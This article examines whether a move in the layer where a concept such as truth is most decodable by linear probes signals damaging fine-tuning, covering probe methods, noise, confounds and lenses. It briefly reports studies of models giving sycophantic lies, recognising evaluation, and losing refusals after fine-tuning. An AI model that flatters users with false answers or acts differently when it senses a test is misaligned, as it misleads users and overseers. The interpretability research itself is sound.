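# Shifts in the layer where a concept is most decodable as a warning sign of damaging fine-tuning

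## What is the proposed warning sign?

A large language model is a neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. A concept, such as the truth of a statement, is easier to detect in the numbers at some layers than at others, and researchers can find the layer where it is easiest to detect by training a simple classifier at each one. The proposed warning sign is that, after further training, the concept becomes easiest to detect at an earlier or later layer. The hypothesis is that such a shift may mean the model has lost abilities or the training has reorganized it in a harmful way. No published study appears to test this conjecture directly, so the evidence for and against it comes from experiments that measured something related.

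### Layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The layers then revise these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the whole computation as a running sum:

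$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention module and the MLP of layer $k$ add to it, and $h_\ell$ is the total after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

For the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", the vector at the last token holds little beyond the word "Army" in the earliest layers. Whether the statement is true depends on who Bruce Darnell is, so attention has to carry information over from the name, and some layer has to supply facts about him. Training determines which layer does this, so it has to be found by measurement.

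### Probes, depth profiles and the peak layer

The usual tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many statements known to be true or false, records the residual stream vector $h$ at one layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. This works only if truth corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues treat that assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

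Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, paired the Bruce Darnell sentence with a false version that ends in "United States Marine Corps". They built as many as a million such examples, covering 37 kinds of fact. Every false ending is true of somebody else, so a probe gains little from learning which endings look suspicious. They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

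With 100,000 labels, they fitted a probe at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first layer did little better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60. The best layer lay between 64 and 80% of the way up the stack in all seven models, and beyond it the scores fell again. A curve of this kind is a depth profile, and its highest point is the peak layer:

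$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \, \mathrm{AUROC}(\ell)$$

The peak shift is $\ell^*_{\text{after}} - \ell^*_{\text{before}}$, where $\ell^*$ is the layer at which the concept is most decodable, measured with the same data and procedure before and after fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the peak for truth was layer 19 of 28. A fine-tuned copy that peaked at layer 15 would have a peak shift of −4 layers, or about 14% of the model's depth.

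To compute the shift, researchers train new probes on the fine-tuned model (refitted probes). A frozen probe, by contrast, is trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. It can fail only because the direction for truth has rotated, even if truth is just as decodable along the new direction.

Some profiles have almost no peak. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, probed seven chat models for which of five personality traits a questionnaire item describes. Accuracy was high by about a fifth of the depth and stayed roughly level through the last layer. On such a plateau, the peak is just the layer that scores slightly higher than its neighbours, and measurement error alone can move it. Truth shows a milder form of this problem in large models. In Wu and Wei's smallest model, the best layer beat the last one by 0.084 in AUROC, but in their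 largest the gap was only 0.018.

### Post-training and what it can cost

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and all later training is called post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the common sequence. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next comes preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the one marked as better. A common method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO). Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check, such as correct answers to maths problems. Anyone with the released weights can then fine-tune the model again for their own purposes.

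A warning sign would be useful because fine-tuning can remove abilities. This can happen even if these stages add little knowledge and mostly teach format and style, as the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view that Laubrock discusses, holds. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Llama-7B, an older model from Meta, on 170,000 commonsense questions. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose from 41.7% to 61.3%, but its average on MMLU, a four-option exam across many subjects, fell from 29.8% to 23.1%, slightly below chance. The fall on MMLU is an example of capability damage, a measured loss of abilities that nobody meant the fine-tuning to remove.

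### Why a move of the peak might mean harm

The idea that layers do their work in an order owes much to Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They studied BERT, a text encoder from Google with 24 layers in its larger version, and looked for the depth at which eight kinds of linguistic information become available. For each kind they trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up. They recorded the improvement $\Delta_\ell$ that each extra layer brought and averaged the layer numbers with those improvements as weights:

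$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \cdot \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell}$$

Parts of speech came first, then phrase structure and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version of BERT showed the same general order at roughly the same relative depths. This expected layer estimates where, on average, an example first becomes solvable, while the peak layer is the one where a probe does best. Tenney and colleagues avoided single-layer probes because information can be spread over several layers and can disappear again in higher layers.

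The argument for the warning sign, applied to truth, starts from the idea that a model builds up the truth of a statement in a regular sequence over its layers. The decodability of truth peaks in the same band of depth in all seven Qwen2.5 models, which suggests that the sequence is not an accident of one training run. Later layers compute with what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. So if fine-tuning moves the peak, it has probably disturbed the sequence, and anything that depended on the sequence may now work badly.

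The argument is reasonable, but the original work does not support two of its steps. Tenney and colleagues found their order only in the aggregate, and a healthy model can depart from it on individual sentences. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT's middle layers first favor reading "toronto" as the city, and later layers favor the team only after the semantic role is clear. Tenney and colleagues also warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. Tools such as the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to an intermediate state, come closer to showing this, and the layer where truth is easiest to decode need not be the layer that matters for the answer.

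### Three things that "damage" can mean

Whether the peak should move at all depends on what has gone wrong, and the word "damage" covers at least three different faults.

Fine-tuning may remove information about the concept. Even a refitted probe then does worse, so the profile must drop. If the loss is even across layers, the peak stays in place. If only the upper layers lose information, the peak moves to a lower layer. If all the information is lost, the profile is flat near 0.5 and noise determines where the peak appears.

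Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, found something close to the uneven case. They compared a model for images and text with a version further trained to control a robot, and probed both for how far away things in a picture are. The probes did worse on the robot version at all 36 layers. The drop was largest in the final layers, where the share of pixels with a roughly correct distance fell from 0.752 to 0.506. Those layers went from the best for decoding distance to the worst. Even here, the information may not be gone. Hackett and colleagues point out that when a linear probe does worse on a second model, that model may hold less information or may hold it in a less linear form, so they used a non-linear probe for their main comparison.

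A second possibility is that the information is still present but fine-tuning has damaged readout, the later computation that turns represented information into an answer. If only readout is damaged, the answers get worse but refitted probes give the same profile as before. The peak does not shift, so the warning sign misses the damage.

Laubrock found that probes could decode the truth of statements with and without negation at or near ceiling in every model he tested, but several base models (models before post-training) did not use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed those answers. Training can also make a model's output worse without a matching change in what probes decode. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a public reinforcement learning run on code over 2,400 steps. Accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from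 0.590 to 0.510, while refitted probes showed no trend.

The diagnosis also depends on which concept one probes. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined two models after fine-tuning that undermined their refusals. A probe for whether a request was harmful still reached an accuracy of 0.98, which suggests a readout failure. But a probe for whether the model would refuse fell at every layer to the score one gets by always guessing the more common label, which suggests that information was lost.

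The third possibility is rearrangement, where the model still computes and uses the concept, but at a different depth or by a different route. The profile should then keep roughly its height while the peak moves. The warning sign suits this case best, because the peak's position adds information that its height does not. But rearrangement is only damage if something works worse afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also used causal tracing, a method that corrupts a model's input, restores the clean activations at one layer and measures how much of the right answer is recovered. In models fine-tuned for maths or code, the layers with the most influence on those tasks had shifted to later layers. Causal tracing measures influence rather than decodability, so this result is not a peak shift, but it does suggest that specialization can move a computation without breaking anything.

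### Three claims to test

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and each could be false while the others hold:

1. Damaging fine-tuning moves the peak.
2. Harmless fine-tuning leaves it where it was.
3. The move appears before ordinary tests show a problem, or reveals damage that they miss.

A proper test of the first claim would need a collection of fine-tuned models, some damaged and some not, with benchmark scores and a peak shift for each. Hackett and colleagues came closest, but they had only one pair of models and did not relate the lost decodability to the robot's performance. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studies fine-tuning that damages safety behaviour, but it applies a frozen probe at only four depths. That is too few to follow a peak, and a frozen probe measures something other than the peak shift.

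At least one study relevant to the second claim measured the peak layer itself. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that truth probes had the same best layer in the base and chat versions of every model family they compared, although in the largest models they sampled only every fifth layer. This supports the second claim but is a problem for the first, because post-training had changed the internal geometry of truth in these models without moving the peak. In the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies (answers changed to agree with the user) with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after it.

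The second claim matters because most fine-tuning is presumably harmless. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 fine-tuning runs do damage, and that the peak moves in 80% of the damaging runs and 20% of the harmless ones. The peak would then move in 40 damaged models and 190 undamaged ones, so only about one in six models with a shifted peak would be damaged.

The third claim depends on how the peak shift compares with the benchmark itself and with other signals from inside the model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict benchmark scores from internal states, and tests it on a model deliberately damaged by adding random noise to its weights. The true score fell from 0.498 to 0.459 with mild noise and 0.292 with strong noise. The probe's predictions also fell, from 0.516 to 0.504 and 0.456, but badly underestimated the size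 of the drop. This probe does not use a peak layer. Measuring a peak shift requires labelled examples and a probe at every layer for each concept of interest, and a developer could spend the same effort on running more tests.

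## How is the most decodable layer measured, and when is a shift real?

Changing the examples, the prompt, the token position or the type of probe can move the measured peak layer even if the model stays the same. So a shift is evidence about the effect of fine-tuning only if the researcher kept all four the same before and after fine-tuning and the shift is larger than measurement error.

### From labelled examples to a peak

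The procedure starts with examples that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied moral concepts in OLMo, a family of open models with publicly released pretraining checkpoints, using sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

Examples collected from different sources need to be matched afterwards. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared benchmark questions with messages that people had typed to a chatbot. The median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message had 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. To prevent this, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and, for each bin, drew an equal number of chat messages in the same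 length range.

The next choice is the token position. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used the last token of each statement, the only position that can receive information from the whole statement. Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all tokens instead. The last token changes with the prompt, though. When Poulis and colleagues wrapped their statements in a question, the last token went from a full stop to a colon, so they also ran a version ending in a full stop to show that the punctuation did not explain their result.

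The researcher then runs the model and records a vector at every layer. Most studies record the residual stream. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recording points per layer in nine language models, on 24 text classification tasks. The residual stream after a layer was never the best point. The best point was usually the output of a normalization step just before the MLP, where the best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. A comparison before and after fine-tuning has to use the same recording point.

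Activation size also varies with depth. Reblitz-Richardson found that typical activations in the one-billion-parameter OLMo model grow about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Many probes penalize large weights, and the penalty has a stronger effect where activations are small, so researchers often rescale each layer's activations before training the probe. They should compute the rescaling from the training examples only.

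Some examples must be kept out of training to test the probe. Poulis and colleagues trained on 70% of their statements and tested on the rest, which for simple sentences about cities meant 1,116 and 478. Both halves of a matched pair belong on the same side of the split, since otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of training examples. Also, if the researcher picks the best of 32 layers by test score, that layer's score is partly luck. Odonnat and colleagues treat scores chosen this way as upper bounds. Using a third set of examples only to pick the layer avoids this problem.

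The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation $\mu$ at each layer and fit one weight vector $w$:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, skips the training and takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes as the concept's direction. The score is then the distance between those averages divided by the typical spread within a class. This score need not peak at the same layer as AUROC, so studies that use different scores do not have directly comparable peaks.

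Scoring every layer gives the depth profile, which often has more than one hump. Henry found an average of 2.21 humps per concept-model pair across 17 concepts and 29 base models. When two humps are almost equally high, a tiny change in the height of either can move the maximum to a distant layer, even though neither hump has moved.

### When to freeze the probe and when to refit it

Measuring a peak shift requires refitting the probes after fine-tuning, because a concept's direction can change substantially between layers. Henry compared the direction at the start of a hump with the direction at its end, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average was 0.285, compared with 0.970 for repeated estimates of a single direction. If fine-tuning moved a computation up by two layers, a probe frozen at the old layer would probably fail even though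 the information was intact two layers later. Frozen probes could then fail at every layer and show no new peak.

Frozen probes test whether a detector that a developer has already installed still works. A probe can fail even if it still ranks examples in the same order, because harmful training may make the old alarm threshold wrong.

Using both probes is more informative than using either alone. If only the frozen probe fails, the concept's direction has probably rotated, while if both fail, the concept has become harder to decode linearly. This interpretation assumes that the prompt stayed the same. Poulis and colleagues found that, in an unchanged Llama model, probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. A developer who also updates the prompt template during fine-tuning could easily attribute such a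 change to the training.

Neither probe shows which layer matters for the output. In BERT, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that part-of-speech information was easy to extract at every layer, but removing it hurt the model's predictions most at particular layers.

### Other ways to summarize a depth profile

The peak uses only one point of the curve. Reblitz-Richardson also reports the onset layer, which is the first layer where accuracy reaches 0.6, and the breadth, which is the share of layers at or above 0.6. The expected layer of Tenney and colleagues, which weights each layer number by the gain at that layer, uses the whole curve. *Derivational Probing* (2025) writes the gain as a difference between scores, $\Delta(\ell) = S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)$. The gains in the denominator then add up to the score at the last layer, $L$, minus the score at layer 0:

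$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta(\ell)}{S(L) - S(0)}$$

| Measure | On a flat, high curve | When scores fall in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | Noise picks the layer | Stays put unless the fall reaches the peak |
| Onset layer | Stays at the first layer | Does not change |
| Breadth | Stays at 1 | Changes only if scores drop below 0.6 |
| Expected layer | Unstable, because the denominator is close to zero | Some weights are negative, and the result can lie outside the model |

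When the curve has a high plateau, onset and breadth are steadier than the peak but also insensitive. They become as noisy as the peak when the curve hovers around 0.6.

A small chance gain in score can move the expected layer a long way. Suppose the score starts at 0.95 and the only real gain is 0.01 at layer 5, so the expected layer is 5. A chance gain of 0.005 at layer 30 would move it to 13.3.

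Negative gains can distort the expected layer even more. If a 32-layer model's score climbs evenly from 0.60 to 0.90 by layer 14 and then falls evenly to 0.70 at layer 32, the formula gives an expected layer of −24.5. Tenney and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their probes were cumulative, and adding a layer rarely hurts a probe that keeps the earlier ones. Even so, they saw performance drop in the last one or two layers, where the added features led the probe to overfit. The formula is unsuitable for an ordinary profile of single-layer probe scores that rises and then falls.

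Different measures can also give different results for the same model. Tenney and colleagues let a probe combine all the layers of the larger BERT. For many tasks the probe put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20, but the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7. Their explanation is that most examples can be resolved early from shallow cues, and only the hard ones need the higher layers. The test sentences also affect the result. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) treats context length as a factor that partly explains why tasks have different expected layers.

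de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found information about parts of speech spread over different layers of a Dutch model, and suggested that combining layers may be more useful than selecting the best one. For a warning sign, this argues for publishing the whole profile and treating the peak as a rough label for it.

### How large a shift can noise produce?

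Suppose a probe on a 32-layer model has an accuracy of 0.91 at layer 14 and 0.90 at layer 22, on 400 test items. The standard error of the higher score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{400}} \approx 0.014$$

which is more than the gap between the layers. In items, the gap is 364 correct against 360. If fine-tuning happened to reverse those counts, the peak would move by eight layers, a quarter of the model's depth, because of four items at each layer.

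That calculation slightly overstates the standard error, because both layers are tested on the same 400 items and only the items on which they disagree affect the gap. If the probe classifies 13 items correctly only at layer 14 and 9 only at layer 22, the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{22}/400 \approx 0.012$, still larger than the gap of 0.01. At that rate of disagreement, the test would need about 2,200 items for the gap to be twice its standard error. Poulis and colleagues used test sets of between 300 and 600 items.

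A paired bootstrap turns this into an interval for the shift itself:

1. Draw 400 items at random from the 400 test items, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If the items form matched pairs, draw whole pairs.
2. Score the probes at every layer of both models on that same draw, and find each model's peak.
3. Subtract the original model's peak from the fine-tuned model's peak.
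4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the shifts is the interval.

Using the same draw for both models means that an unusually hard batch of items affects both and partly cancels out.

In the example, layer 22 would score higher than layer 14 in about 20% of draws from the original model. If we assume for simplicity that layer 14 scores higher than layer 22 equally often in the fine-tuned model, that the two models' errors are unrelated, and that no other layer is ever the most decodable, the shift is +8 in about 65% of draws, 0 in 31% and −8 in 4%. The 95% interval therefore runs from −8 to +8, so the apparent shift of eight layers is compatible with no shift.

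The peak layer is even less reliable when decodability is flat across several layers. If nine neighbouring layers are equally good and the highest score falls on one of them at random in each measurement, two measurements of the same unchanged model will give different peaks eight times out of nine. On average, the two peaks will be about three layers apart. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are correlated between neighbouring layers, but a shift of two or three layers on a flat profile deserves little attention.

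The bootstrap above resamples the test items but keeps the trained probes fixed, so it omits the variation that comes from training the probes. Retraining a probe on another split or from another random starting point can also move the peak. Reblitz-Richardson calls the peak layer unstable across probe seeds in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and therefore draws no conclusions from it. A full interval would include both retrained probes and resampled test items.

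### What the probe may be detecting instead

A shift can be statistically reliable and still have nothing to do with the concept, for example when accuracy is saturated, meaning close to its maximum in every layer. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy on the "betrayed" and "greeted" pairs averaged about 95% over all 16 layers by step 4,000 of pretraining and stayed there through step 36,000, the last checkpoint. The position of the peak is almost meaningless when all layers score this high.

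Reblitz-Richardson proposes a second measurement for such cases, which is how much random noise must be added to the activations to push the probe's accuracy below 0.6. In one experiment, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on Darwin, and one on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong". The best probe accuracies were nearly identical (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750), but the probe on the copy trained on repetitive statements fell below 0.6 with less noise.

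The noise measure also has a flaw, which Reblitz-Richardson found and corrected. A fixed amount of noise disturbs larger activations less. After the correction, the fairy-tale copy still tolerated 0.44 units more noise than the repetitive copy, but the paired bootstrap interval ran from 0.01 to 0.91, which only just excludes zero. The correction also removed most of the change that the original measure had shown during later pretraining. The measure looks useful as a supplement, but less powerful than the paper's title suggests.

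Wording is another problem. Even a randomly initialized model turns each word into its own vector, so a probe can separate two classes with different vocabularies before the model has learned anything about the concept. For each of four datasets, Reblitz-Richardson measured how well a classifier could do from word counts alone, and compared this with how early in pretraining a probe on the model reached an average accuracy of 0.70:

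| Dataset | Accuracy from word counts alone | Step at which the probe reached 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative adjectives | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning from context | 0.63 | 5,000 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 |

One would expect this order if the probes were mostly detecting vocabulary. The moral-word probe was already slightly above chance, at 0.59, before training began.

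The third dataset was meant to avoid this problem. The sentences in each pair describe the same action but differ in a mild word, as in giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the changed words with the other three. On the finished model, the probe scored 0.848 and the word-count classifier scored 0.598, which is good evidence that the probe detects something beyond vocabulary.

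On these pairs, the best layer settled between layers 8 and 10 of 16 early in pretraining and stayed there up to step 36,000. In the finished model it was layer 7. That could be a small real shift, but it could equally be noise, because the peak can be unstable.

A probe can also detect the format of a prompt instead of the concept. Devbunova tested probes that other researchers had used as evidence that models recognize when they are being evaluated. A probe trained to separate benchmark questions from chat messages did so almost perfectly. Devbunova then had another language model rewrite the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, without any hint of a test. At layer 24 of a 32-layer Llama model, the probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation.

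A new probe trained on data with both kinds of request in both formats made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. This shows that the original probe relied on format. It is weaker evidence that the new probe detects evaluation, because all the conversational "evaluation" examples came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognize.

The original probe misclassified between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten messages at every layer Devbunova reports, so the depth profile did not reveal the problem. This is troubling for peak shifts because chat fine-tuning teaches a model to handle particular formats, and could well change the layer where format is easiest to decode without affecting the concept.

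Truth probes have a similar problem that depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", again in a 32-layer Llama model. The probes were almost perfect from layer 4. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that responds to whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because a matching pair makes a negated sentence false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of sentence.

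On plain sentences, layer 6 and layer 18 may score almost the same for different reasons. In that case, a peak that moves from one to the other after fine-tuning has moved between two features, and the model's handling of truth may not have changed. Including negated sentences in the test would show when early layers are decoding a feature that matches truth only on plain sentences.

The peak layer for truth also depends on the kind of statement tested. Probes for arithmetic and for statements that require counting cities in a list performed best at much later layers than probes for simple facts. Replacing some easy statements with hard ones between two measurements could therefore shift the peak even if the model hadn't changed.

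### When the test data move away from the training data

The best layer also depends on how closely the test data resemble the model's training data. The clearest evidence comes from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed one such model, with 86 million parameters, on several image datasets. The last layers did well on photographs of flowers, which resemble the pretraining data. They did much worse on small photographs with heavy speckle noise, where the best layer was in the middle of the model. The researchers suggest that layers near the output specialize in the data and task of pretraining.

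That comparison ranked the datasets by how well the model did on them after fine-tuning, which doesn't separate unfamiliar images from hard ones. A later and larger experiment by Odonnat and colleagues controls for this better. They trained probes on 15 vision models using clean photographs, then tested them on the same kind of photograph with increasing corruption. As the corruption grew, the best layer moved earlier. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the whole shift came from the test images.

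This could mimic damage in a language model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medical conversations and measures the peak for truth before and after with the same encyclopedia-style sentences. After fine-tuning, those sentences are further from the data the model last trained on. If language models behave like the vision models, the late layers would become worse at separating true sentences from false ones and the peak would move earlier, even if the model answered questions as well as before. The robot model of Hackett and colleagues has a similar profile, with the final layers losing the most information about distance. Odonnat and colleagues varied the data shift only in vision models, so this remains a conjecture for language models.

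A shift in the opposite direction, toward later layers, can be a sign of success. After Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned the 86-million-parameter model on each dataset, probe accuracy on that dataset increased with depth up to the last layer. On the noisy images, the peak moved from the middle of the model to the end, and the model improved at the task. This may be an extreme case, because the probe tested exactly what the fine-tuning had taught.

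A developer can check for the effect by measuring the shift on two test sets, one that resembles the original training data and one that resembles the fine-tuning data. If the peak moves earlier on the first set and later on the second, specialization is a more likely explanation than a general loss.

### Minimum controls for claiming a shift

A claim that fine-tuning has moved the peak should meet at least these conditions:

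- The two measurements use the same examples, prompt template, token position, recording point and type of probe, with probes refitted on each model.
- The researcher publishes both depth profiles in full, so that readers can see plateaus, second humps and scores near the ceiling.
- A paired bootstrap interval for the shift excludes zero, and the shift is larger than what appears when the researcher measures the original model twice with different splits and seeds.
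- The probes clearly beat a classifier that has only the words, and still work on wordings and formats that were absent from their training. For truth, this includes negated statements.
- The shift appears on more than one test set, including one close to the fine-tuning data.
- A comparison model, fine-tuned for as long on harmless data, does not show the same shift.

The last condition is the most demanding because it requires a second training run. Without that run, a researcher can show that the peak moved but cannot tell whether the harmful content of the training contributed to the shift.

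## Does the model use a concept at the layer where it is easiest to decode?

Often it does not. The question "where is truth in this model?" has at least three answers:

- the layer where a probe decodes truth best, which is the peak layer
- the layer where truth begins to affect which token the model would predict
- the layer where changing the representation of truth changes the model's behaviour

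A peak shift shows a change only in the first of these three layers, the one where the concept is easiest to decode. The layers can be far apart even in a healthy model and may not move together, so a shifted peak alone is not good evidence that fine-tuning has moved the computation behind the answer.

### Getting predictions from a middle layer

To predict a token, a language model takes the residual stream vector after its last layer, normalizes it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same steps to the vector at an earlier layer:

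$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$. For a question with two possible answers, the prediction reduces to a single number, the log-odds. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, subtract one answer's column of $W_U$ from the other's to get a direction $v$, so the log-odds at layer $\ell$ are the dot product of the normalized $h_\ell$ and $v$. A linear probe computes nearly the same thing, $w \cdot h_\ell + b$, but the researcher fits $w$ to labelled examples, whereas $v$ comes from the model's output layer. If $w$ and $v$ point in different directions, truth can be easy to decode at a layer where the lens favours neither answer.

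The logit lens is unreliable in early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that it treats everything the later layers would add as zero. Those layers may add a large vector that is similar for every input and that the output layer depends on. Models can also encode the same feature differently at different depths, while the unembedding matrix $W_U$ fits only the final encoding. On the paper's example text, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model. In two other models, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

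Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the encoding at layer $\ell$ into the one the output layer uses. Training adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. The training uses no labels for truth or any other concept, so the lens has less opportunity than a probe to learn the task by itself.

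A better lens still shows mostly guesses in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to four models that were continuing Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the final predictions. The model changed roughly 80% of those early guesses by its last layer.

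### Using a lens on a fine-tuned model

As with a probe, researchers must choose whether to freeze a tuned lens or refit it after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes how layer 12 encodes information, a lens fitted to the original model may decode that layer poorly. The correct answer then seems to appear at a later layer, although the model may still compute it as early as before.

Belrose and colleagues found that this problem was small in one case. They took the corrections $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ fitted to LLaMA-13B and applied them to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On general text, the copied lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from the final predictions than a lens fitted to Vicuna. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. But Vicuna is a successful fine-tune, and damaging training is probably more likely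 to change the encoding. A lens can also be accurate on average while misplacing the depth of a particular kind of answer.

Refitting the lens has a drawback too, because it is trained to match the final output of whichever model it is fitted to. If a damaged model confidently gives wrong answers, the refitted lens learns to predict those wrong answers from earlier layers. For this reason, *The Convergence Gap* (2026) supplements its tuned-lens curves with results from the plain lens and with checks that do not use the final output as a reference. It finds that instruction-tuned models settle on their predictions later than base models, though the delay is smaller without the models' normal chat template.

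### The first layer with the right answer

With a lens, one can measure the depth at which an answer first appears. For a question $x$ with correct token $t$, the first-correct-answer depth is

$$D(x) = \min\{\ell : t \text{ is the top-ranked token at layer } \ell\}$$

Gupta and colleagues use a more general version, the earliest layer at which the answer reaches a chosen rank. They found that the first token of a factual answer reaches that rank at a later layer than the tokens after it. Once a model has produced "New", for example, the rest of "New York City" is easier to predict. A comparison of two checkpoints should therefore use the same token of the answer in both.

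$D(x)$ can be small by chance. On a sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" through nearly all layers, so for a favourable review the right answer could reach the top before the model had processed the review properly. A stricter measure is the first layer from which the right answer stays on top through the final layer. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of this, the last layer at which the answer crosses the threshold, and found a similar overall pattern.

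They also counted only questions that the model answered correctly, which makes it harder to compare a model before and after damage. Suppose a damaged model fails the hardest questions, which tend to need the most layers. Its average $D(x)$ over the remaining questions would fall, and the model would seem to find answers earlier. Comparing only questions that both models answer correctly avoids this, but leaves out the questions that the damaged model can no longer answer.

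A model's answer can be decodable many layers before the logit lens shows it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". At layer 5, a small non-linear network predicted the correct token from the residual stream 91% of the time. The logit lens was never correct before layer 18 and reached 60% accuracy at layer 20. Billa attributes the gap to non-linear encoding. Another possible explanation is that the network, which was trained on 80% of only 433 prompts, learned part of the task itself. Because the logit lens is just one linear projection, an ordinary linear probe might also have succeeded at early layers.

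Gupta and colleagues found some causal support for what the tuned lens shows. They used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with activations from another. They took the vector at one layer while a model was classifying sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a four-option exam question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The change came at about the depth where, according to the tuned lens, the valid options have reached the top of the model's ranking.

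### Sycophancy at three different depths

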